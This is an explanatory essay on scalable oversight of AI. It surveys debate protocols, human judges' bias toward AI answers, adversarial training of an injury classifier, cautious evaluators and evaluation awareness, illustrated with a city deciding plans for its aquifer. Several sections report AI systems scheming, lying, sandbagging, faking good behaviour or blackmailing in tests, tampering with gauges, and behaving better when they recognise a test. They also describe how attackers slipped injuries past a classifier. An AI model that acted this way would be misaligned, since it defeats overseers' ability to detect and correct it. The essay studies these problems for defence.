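Prover–estimator debate gives the opponent a new role, the estimator. The prover splits the main claim into parts, and the estimator gives each part a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a part and says its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

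The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If one of 200 parts is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each part a probability of 99.5%. The prover can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. But the 200 doubts of half a percentage point add up to 100 points, so the parts no longer adequately support a claim that depends on all of them.

The same doubts would defeat a true claim that needed all 200 parts. The protocol therefore guarantees success for an honest prover only if the prover's argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't much change the probability of the main claim. A claim that the wells will stay fresh might be stable if it rests on several kinds of evidence, so that slightly less confidence in one kind has little effect on the conclusion. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol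 rejects the claim even if it is true. Wrongly rejecting an irreversible plan is safer than wrongly approving it, but a city that needs water might have every plan rejected.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results under their assumptions. An honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument whose parts it can solve. Even if the argument is unstable, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. Winning on average could still let a rare bad plan through, and both results assume that human judgement is right about the smallest questions. Three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper, caused by the way that version defined stability.

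Experiments with weak judges have used simpler debates. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes studies from 2023 and 2024 that found debate produced more accurate judgements than consultancy, in which a single expert or AI model argues for an answer. The researchers had the consultant argue for the right answer only half the time. In one of the studies, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

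Beating a consultant that is assigned its answer is a low bar for debate, because a capable model that chooses its own answer is often right. In another 2024 study, with weak language models as judges, the consultant could argue for the answer it preferred. Debate then had no consistent advantage overall, though the judges did better with it in the cases an official cares about most, where the stronger model was wrong.

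The debate game of Engels and colleagues also gave an encouraging result for single steps. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not win more often. But the questions were equally hard throughout, and Recchia and colleagues point out that the more capable judges may simply have known more of the answers.

### Questions that stay hard after splitting

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all assume that a person can judge the smallest questions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this holds for safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

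Some parts of that work are crisp, such as proving a mathematical result. Others are fuzzy, with no clear standard for a good answer, and experts may disagree about them. One fuzzy question is how much we can learn about a new and more powerful model from an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model. Splitting the assessment into parts may leave this question as one of the parts. Similarly, the official might have to decide how much can be learned from another city's ruined aquifer when the rock there is different. Assistants can describe the rock, but somebody still has to decide how much the difference matters.

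Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true. They note that scientists have often judged such questions badly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves. Physics recovered because researchers kept testing the idea, but an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone finds the mistake.

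The parts also have to be recombined, which is hard when their uncertainties are correlated. Suppose ten studies test whether an evaluator is reliable. A reliable evaluator passes each study with probability 0.8 and an unreliable one with probability 0.2. If the studies are independent and the evaluator passes all ten, even odds that it is reliable rise to 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption, and that every evaluator would then pass them all. The probability of ten passes is

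for a reliable evaluator: 0.95 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.05 ≈ 0.152

for an unreliable evaluator: 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.05 ≈ 0.050

The odds that the conclusion is true are then only about three to one. An official who overlooked the 5% would be almost certain of a conclusion that has about a one in four chance of being false, even though each study was done properly.

Shared assumptions of this kind can come from AI agents with the same weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, or studies that use the same methods. Some connections affect a group of studies without showing up between any two of them. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the studies that assumed it couldn't will fail at once.

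An agent could pick out a few key studies so that people have less evidence to combine, but they would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way to combine such evidence, because most assume that the parts fit together simply, as in a deductive proof. Prover–estimator debate does use probabilities, but it rejects fragile arguments, so people still have to work out how the pieces of evidence are connected.

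Safety engineers already map such connections with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how uncertain claims depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. Developers would score the new studies by how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. People would then have less to read and fewer connections to keep track of.

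### Judges who expect the AI to be right

People at the base of a stack may also be biased towards the AI system they are checking. Recchia and colleagues tested this in two studies. In the first, 192 people answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and could then change their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right.

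Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers had no clear advantage overall, but they were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong.

The second study gave 106 freelancers more time and better tools. They saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, which were again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. That half scored 73%, and the other half scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to be useful.

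After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant who found support for one of the model's claims may have taken it as support for the whole answer. The problem persisted in a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%, and two of them beat everyone in the main study.

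The models were from 2023 and the forms of help were very simple, so the results don't rule out better forms of help. But they suggest how errors could pass from one evaluator to the next. If an official mostly follows the current evaluator and developers train the next one on the official's verdicts, the new evaluator will learn the old one's mistakes. More accurate models could make this worse by giving the official more reason to trust them.

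### Non-experts with help, experts as the check

Researchers can test whether AI assistance works through a method called sandwiching. They choose tasks on which an AI system does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts make a judgement with the system's help, and experts then check it. For example, a water company could ask its accountants to assess old pumping plans with an evaluator's help, then compare their verdicts with those of its hydrologists.

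An early test in 2022 looked promising because people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy combines the person's knowledge with the model's but requires little judgment, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

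Bowkis and colleagues want to run such tests on fuzzy research questions that experts can judge and non-experts can't. They also suggest using research projects finished after a model's training data ends. Unlike ordinary exam questions, either kind of test could show whether a protocol improves judgements of connected evidence.

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can check the whole answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show that narrow specialists can still provide useful labels by ruling answers out. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't heart disease. Suppose each question has K possible answers, one of which is right, and a specialist rules out a randomly chosen wrong one. If a model avoids the ruled-out answer in a share q of cases, its accuracy can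 be estimated as

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four possible answers and q = 0.9, the estimate is 70%. Matching the precision of ordinary labels takes nearly four times as many of these. The method measures only a model's average accuracy, so it can't show whether any single answer is right. It also needs a list of options that includes the right one, which an official can't count on having when a plan might fail in a way nobody has thought of.

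Sandwiching has a similar limit. Language models learn from text that contains much of the experts' knowledge, so an assistant that helps accountants reach a hydrologist's conclusions may be passing on what hydrologists have written. If a plan were beyond the hydrologists' own understanding, the assistant would have to explain something that no person has worked out before. Sandwiching could therefore miss a later failure, as Christiano warned about tests with weakened overseers.

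Experts also learned much of what they know from results. For a plan that is too dangerous to train on and has no close precedent, they would be forecasting too, and might need help from the same evaluators the official uses. If they used that help, their agreement would not be an independent check.

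## Substitutes for dangerous training examples

Developers can't label a plan by carrying it out if it is too dangerous, but they can look for other ways to teach an evaluator to judge such plans. Experts can grade written plans, researchers can invent dangerous cases, and an evaluator can refuse to approve anything it can't judge. Each substitute assumes something about cases that nobody has seen.

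### Judging plans on paper

A panel of hydrologists could read a thousand plans for the city's only aquifer and mark each one safe or harmful. The city could then train an evaluator on these judgments without pumping any water. This is the process-based scoring that Christiano had in mind, and it works for any plan that people can safely read.

The marks are forecasts, however. Let e be the share of plans that the panel marks wrongly, and d the share on which the evaluator disagrees with the panel. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the evaluator is wrong when it agrees with a wrong mark or disagrees with a right one. Its true error rate therefore lies between these limits:

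|e − d| ≤ true error ≤ e + d

If the panel is wrong about 10% of plans (e) and the evaluator disagrees with the panel on 2% (d), the evaluator is wrong about 8% to 12%. Testing the evaluator on more plans marked by the same panel gives a better estimate of d but no information about e. The city could estimate e from old plans with known results, if it assumes that the panel forecasts unprecedented plans as well as ordinary ones.

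Training on many marks can average out individual hydrologists' random mistakes, and the evaluator may become more accurate than the panel. But if the hydrologists all wrongly believe that the rock under the city is sealed, the evaluator will learn that belief.

When people can't judge an AI system's work directly, Carlsmith suggests relying more on evidence about how the system produced it. If the planner's reasoning includes ways to keep the salt gauge showing fresh water, the panel can reject the plan without understanding the hydrology. Carlsmith worries that people may not notice when their ability to evaluate starts to fail, and may then reward bad behaviour.

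### Inventing dangerous cases

An engineer could take a sound pumping plan, hide a fatal flaw in it, and label it harmful. The label is right even if the panel would have missed the flaw, because the engineer put it there. Adversarial training uses cases like this. People search for harmful inputs that a model accepts, then train the model to reject them.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used injuries to fictional characters as a harmless substitute for catastrophe. The project was Christiano's idea, and the researchers worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a separate classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury to a character.

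The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each.

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored as very unlikely to be injuries.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier.
3. Contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

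Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a contractor needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the classifiers missed two or three of 2,447 injuries both before and after training. With two misses in 2,447, a classifier's true miss rate could still be as high as about one in 390, at 95% confidence.

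Random tests therefore didn't reveal an improvement that deliberate attacks did. The two measurements also used different thresholds. An attack counted if the classifier scored an injury below 5%, while the filter for ordinary stories blocked anything above about 0.2%. This strict filter rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts, but people liked the filtered stories almost as much as unfiltered ones. Wrongly rejecting a city's plan could matter more, because the city may not have another sound one, while the story writer could easily produce another sentence.

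Some failures remained. The contractors' later examples seemed milder, such as a passage that only implied a character's father had died. But when the researchers used the tool themselves, they found ways to get direct injuries past the classifier. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of these weaknesses had probably been there from the start.

Ziegler and colleagues assumed that overseers can recognise a catastrophe in any training example but are too expensive to consult about every case once the model is in use. They chose injuries partly because non-experts can recognise them. People may not recognise the catastrophe in a plan that is too dangerous to train on. Adversarial training can find more examples of dangers that people understand, but it depends on someone understanding those dangers first.

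A more recent proposal, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, would have developers train an AI system on made-up decisions about its own conduct, such as whether to help a persuasive user copy the system out of its developer's control. The essay uses forks to explain how far such training might generalise. A system that has seen forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four. A fork with six tines is harder, even if its material, shape and lighting are familiar, because it falls outside the training set in one important respect, the number of tines.

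A catastrophic plan may also be unfamiliar in just one respect, and developers have to guess which respect to vary. The essay reports no experiment, and it warns that the training could backfire if a capable system comes to see it as a lie about its goals.

### Detectors trained on synthetic conversations

AI models can also write the invented cases. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. A conversation was high-stakes if the text suggested that the model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal state, to tell the two kinds apart inside Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta.

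They then tested the probes on six outside datasets, most of them written by people, including medical notes and messages about mental health. On average, a probe ranked a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one more than 91% of the time. A probe needed about a millionth as much computation as a language model doing the same job, because the main model had already computed the internal state.

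A detector for rare cases also has to avoid false alarms. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts, and the best language model caught 55%. Half the test texts were high-stakes. If only one in a thousand were, about 96% of the probe's alarms would be false. The researchers therefore recommend using probes, which take little compute, as a first filter with a looser threshold, and sending doubtful cases to a judge that uses more compute.

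Particular words could mislead the probe. It flagged somebody who had collected a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". A request for advice on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

GPT-4o labelled both the training and test texts, and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones, so the probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes. Human checks mostly agreed with the labels. Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of data the probe would be used on improved its accuracy, and with more of them it outperformed the best language model monitor. Developers lack such real examples for plans too dangerous to train on.

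The probe also has an easier task than the city's evaluator, because it only has to detect that a conversation concerns something important, such as an irreversible decision about the aquifer. The city can use it to find plans that need a careful review, but not to determine which of them are safe.

### Refusing when the answer is uncertain

An evaluator can protect the city from some plans without knowing whether they are harmful. Suppose a plan brings a benefit B if it is sound and a loss L if it fails, both compared with doing nothing. If the chance of failure is p, approving the plan is worthwhile on average only when

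p < B / (B + L)

If losing the aquifer would be 999 times as bad as the plan's success would be good, the plan is worth carrying out only if its chance of failure is below one in a thousand. An evaluator that can only narrow that chance to between 0.01% and 2% should refuse the plan.

This rule requires the evaluator to estimate its own uncertainty accurately. An evaluator that learned from one-day schedules that high pressure is always good may be confident about the plan that ruins the wells. The rule also requires a safe alternative, because refusing every plan is dangerous too if the reservoirs are empty.

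### Calibrating caution after each result

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a method that adjusts how cautious an AI agent is as it works.

1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for usefulness. One of the actions must be a harmless fallback, such as doing nothing.
2. Weaker AI overseers score every action. An action's penalty Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback.
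3. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, so a larger λ makes it more cautious.
4. Somebody observes the loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1, and the method updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of harm the developers will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions offset one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near one in twenty.

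Let λ₀ be the starting value and λ_safe a value at which the agent always chooses the fallback. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions

average loss ≤ α + [(λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

This guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the cases, whereas calibration methods often set a threshold on past cases and assume that new cases will resemble them. The guarantee requires the fallback to be harmless and the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from it. If they score a ruinous plan exactly like the fallback, the plan's penalty is zero and no value of λ will stop it.

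The problem of missing examples returns in step 4, because the method needs data on the harm its actions cause. If λ_safe is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the limit in this example after n actions is 0.05 + 11/n. After 1,100 actions it is 0.06, but for the first action it is 11.05, which gives no protection because a loss can't exceed 1. The city could start with a very high λ, but the method lowers it after every harmless action, so the agent may take increasingly risky actions until one causes harm.

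Slow feedback weakens the guarantee further. If results arrive up to D actions late, the limit grows by D/n. If a city makes one decision a day and waits ten years for each result, this extra term takes a century to fall to 0.1.

The method worked well where harm was frequent and visible. In one experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each fix in ten separate calls, seeing only four random files from the project.

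| Method | Flawed fixes chosen | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of harm stayed close to the 5% target, but with that target the agent solved only slightly more problems than the fallback. In a text adventure game where characters can lie, steal or hurt people, a target of 15% reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

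The researchers planted the security flaws, so the method got immediate feedback whenever it chose one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If losing the city's only aquifer counts as a loss of 1, a long-run loss rate of 5% is meaningless, because the city can lose the aquifer only once.

### Trusting the most pessimistic plausible theory

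In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a way to limit harm without anyone having to see it first. They consider a set of competing theories of the world and assume that one of them is true. A cautious evaluator would exclude the theories that fit the evidence badly, then rely on whichever remaining theory predicts the greatest risk of harm.

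Suppose the city has three theories about the rock near the coast. Each starts with a weight, called its prior, and evidence raises or lowers the weight according to how well the theory predicted it. With invented numbers, the weights today are:

| Theory | Weight today | Chance that the plan ruins the aquifer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed rock | 90% | 0.1% |
| Slow leak | 8% | 5% |
| Open crack to the sea | 2% | 90% |

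The weighted average chance of ruin is about 2.3%. The cautious method instead ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the theories ranked above it. (α is a cutoff, not an accepted rate of harm.) It then uses the highest chance of ruin among the theories it keeps. If α is 1%, the method keeps all three theories and gives 90%. If α is 5%, it drops the crack theory and gives 5%.

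Bengio and colleagues prove that this answer is at least as high as the true chance of harm, for every action and at every time, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

The proof works because evidence rarely counts heavily against a true theory. The chance that a true theory's weight ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If the crack is real and had a prior of 30%, there is at most a 5% chance that its weight ever falls below 1.5%. Any α below 1.5% therefore keeps it on the list with at least 95% probability.

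The condition is hard to satisfy for dangers that people consider far-fetched. If the crack's prior was one in 10,000, α has to be below 0.0005%, and the list may then include so many odd theories that almost any plan is dangerous according to at least one of them. If nobody thought of the crack and its prior was zero, no α is small enough.

Safe observations can help if the theories predict different things about them. A year of readings from the coastal wells might be strong evidence against a crack. But if two theories make the same predictions about everything the city can safely observe, every reading changes their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. The verdict on the ten-year plan then depends on the priors, which somebody had to choose without the dangerous examples.

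Tampering with a gauge creates a similar problem. One theory defines harm as the wells turning salty, and another as the gauge recording salt. The theories agree while the gauge works, but after tampering the readings support the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α very probably keeps both theories on the list until the first failure. If the theory about the wells also counts tampering as harm, an AI system could avoid tampering.

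In a test of the method, an agent played a simple game in which it chose among ten actions and died if a reward was too high. When α was small, the method blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was near 1, the method blocked little and the agent often died. At values in between, the method did about as well as using the average chance of harm.

The game had at most 1,024 theories, so a computer could weigh them all. For real plans, a neural network would have to estimate the theories' weights. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct that network's errors and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit them.

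### Safe inputs and dangerous inputs

An AI system may also behave differently once it has real power. Carlsmith calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI system a real chance to escape human control, and safe if it doesn't. Developers can train and test a system only on safe inputs, but they need it to behave well on the dangerous ones it will meet. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". For the city's evaluator, the equivalent of a dangerous input is a plan that people will carry out if the evaluator approves it.

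People sometimes make such judgements successfully. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. To reach similar confidence in an AI system, developers would first have to get it to follow instructions on safe inputs, which requires judging its behaviour accurately. They would also have to make sure it isn't pretending. They could then study how its good behaviour carries over to new situations.

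Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system that has learned not to press a button that would give it more computing power. Its developers have never tested it with fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They can leave fans of three other teams out of training, then check that the system doesn't press the button when it first encounters each group. If it doesn't, and it isn't trying to mislead anyone, it probably won't press the button with Dolphins fans either.

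The step from safe to dangerous inputs may not resemble any step that developers can test. Having real power might change how a system behaves, much as it can corrupt people. Carlsmith advises against making a system more capable and giving it dangerous options at the same time, because greater capability may change its behaviour in less predictable ways.

Developers could try to make a safe input look dangerous, for example by giving the system an apparently unguarded way out of the laboratory and seeing whether it tries to leave. If the system believes the opportunity is real, developers can safely learn what it would do with a real one. But a system smarter than its testers may notice the deception and wait for a real opportunity. Some opportunities are also hard to fake, such as those that would come from years of technological progress. Carlsmith thinks altering the system's internal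 picture of the world might make fakes more convincing, but doesn't think developers can count on this.

### Models that recognise tests

Current models already notice some tests. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly underperforming, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though a few serious failures remained.

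Some of this improvement may have come from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the researchers showed this recognition itself reduced scheming. Apollo Research acknowledges that models are getting better at recognising its evaluations as tests, which makes the results harder to interpret.

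A simple calculation shows how much recognition could hide. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share m of real cases, recognises a share w of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. Testers then see misbehaviour in a share

(1 − w) × m

of tests. If w were 20%, for example, they would miss a fifth of the misbehaviour. For recognition alone to explain o3's improvement, the trained model would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests, so the training probably changed its behaviour too. But researchers detect recognition by reading what a model writes, and a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

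An evaluator could have the same problem. If it judges plans more carefully when it recognises a test, its score on archived plans will be too high. The city could make its tests resemble real reviews as closely as possible, but a plan that would decide the future of its only aquifer may be hard to fake.

### Are the hard cases still to come?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that researchers have so far faced the easy version of the alignment problem. He considers most current models well aligned. People can still understand what these models do by reading a record of it, even if they need AI help with the longest records. When models resorted to blackmail or faked good behaviour in tests, researchers could tell, partly because the models wrote out their reasons. Fixing such problems is therefore only weak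 evidence that researchers can fix systems whose mistakes people can't see.

Hubinger is most worried about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because it rewards gaining resources and influence. In early 2024 he estimated a 20% to 25% chance that such training would lead to catastrophe.

Another substitute for dangerous examples, and one of his main remedies, is to use model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately build with flaws. Because the researchers know what the flaws are, they can check whether their methods find and fix them. He expects that the best evidence that a future training method is safe will have to come from tests like these. The tests rely on the assumption that a flaw that arises by itself will resemble one that somebody built.

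A commenter replied that people may never have to make a large leap. If today's model is trustworthy, it can help them check a slightly more capable one, which can then help with the next. For most of its training, the new model is less capable than the old one, so developers can give it good values early. They can also learn from failures, as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. The commenter cited the early sandwiching test as evidence, but the reanalysis by Recchia and colleagues makes that result less encouraging.

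Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and has a reasonable chance of working. But he thought the gap between successive models would grow, because AI progress is exponential. Another participant objected that this depends on how progress is measured. The length of tasks that models can complete grows exponentially, while ratings based on how often one model beats another rise at a roughly steady rate. Neither directly measures how hard the next model is to oversee.

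Hubinger's other answer is that a misaligned model that helps to build its successor could give it the same hidden goals, with no visible failure for developers to learn from. This could happen whatever the size of the steps. He added that Anthropic still relied heavily on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

Small steps make each shift in ability smaller, but errors can still build up over many steps, and a small shift in ability may still bring a large shift in danger. A planner only slightly better than the last might be the first that can design a plan to drain the whole aquifer, and the evaluator would have no results from plans of that kind.

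Carlsmith accepts that every generation has to make its own leap to new dangerous inputs, with no second chance if it fails. But no single generation has to cover the whole distance, and a generation that people have made safe can help with the next. A successful leap is also evidence that the method works. The city would not have that evidence until it judged its second irreversible plan.
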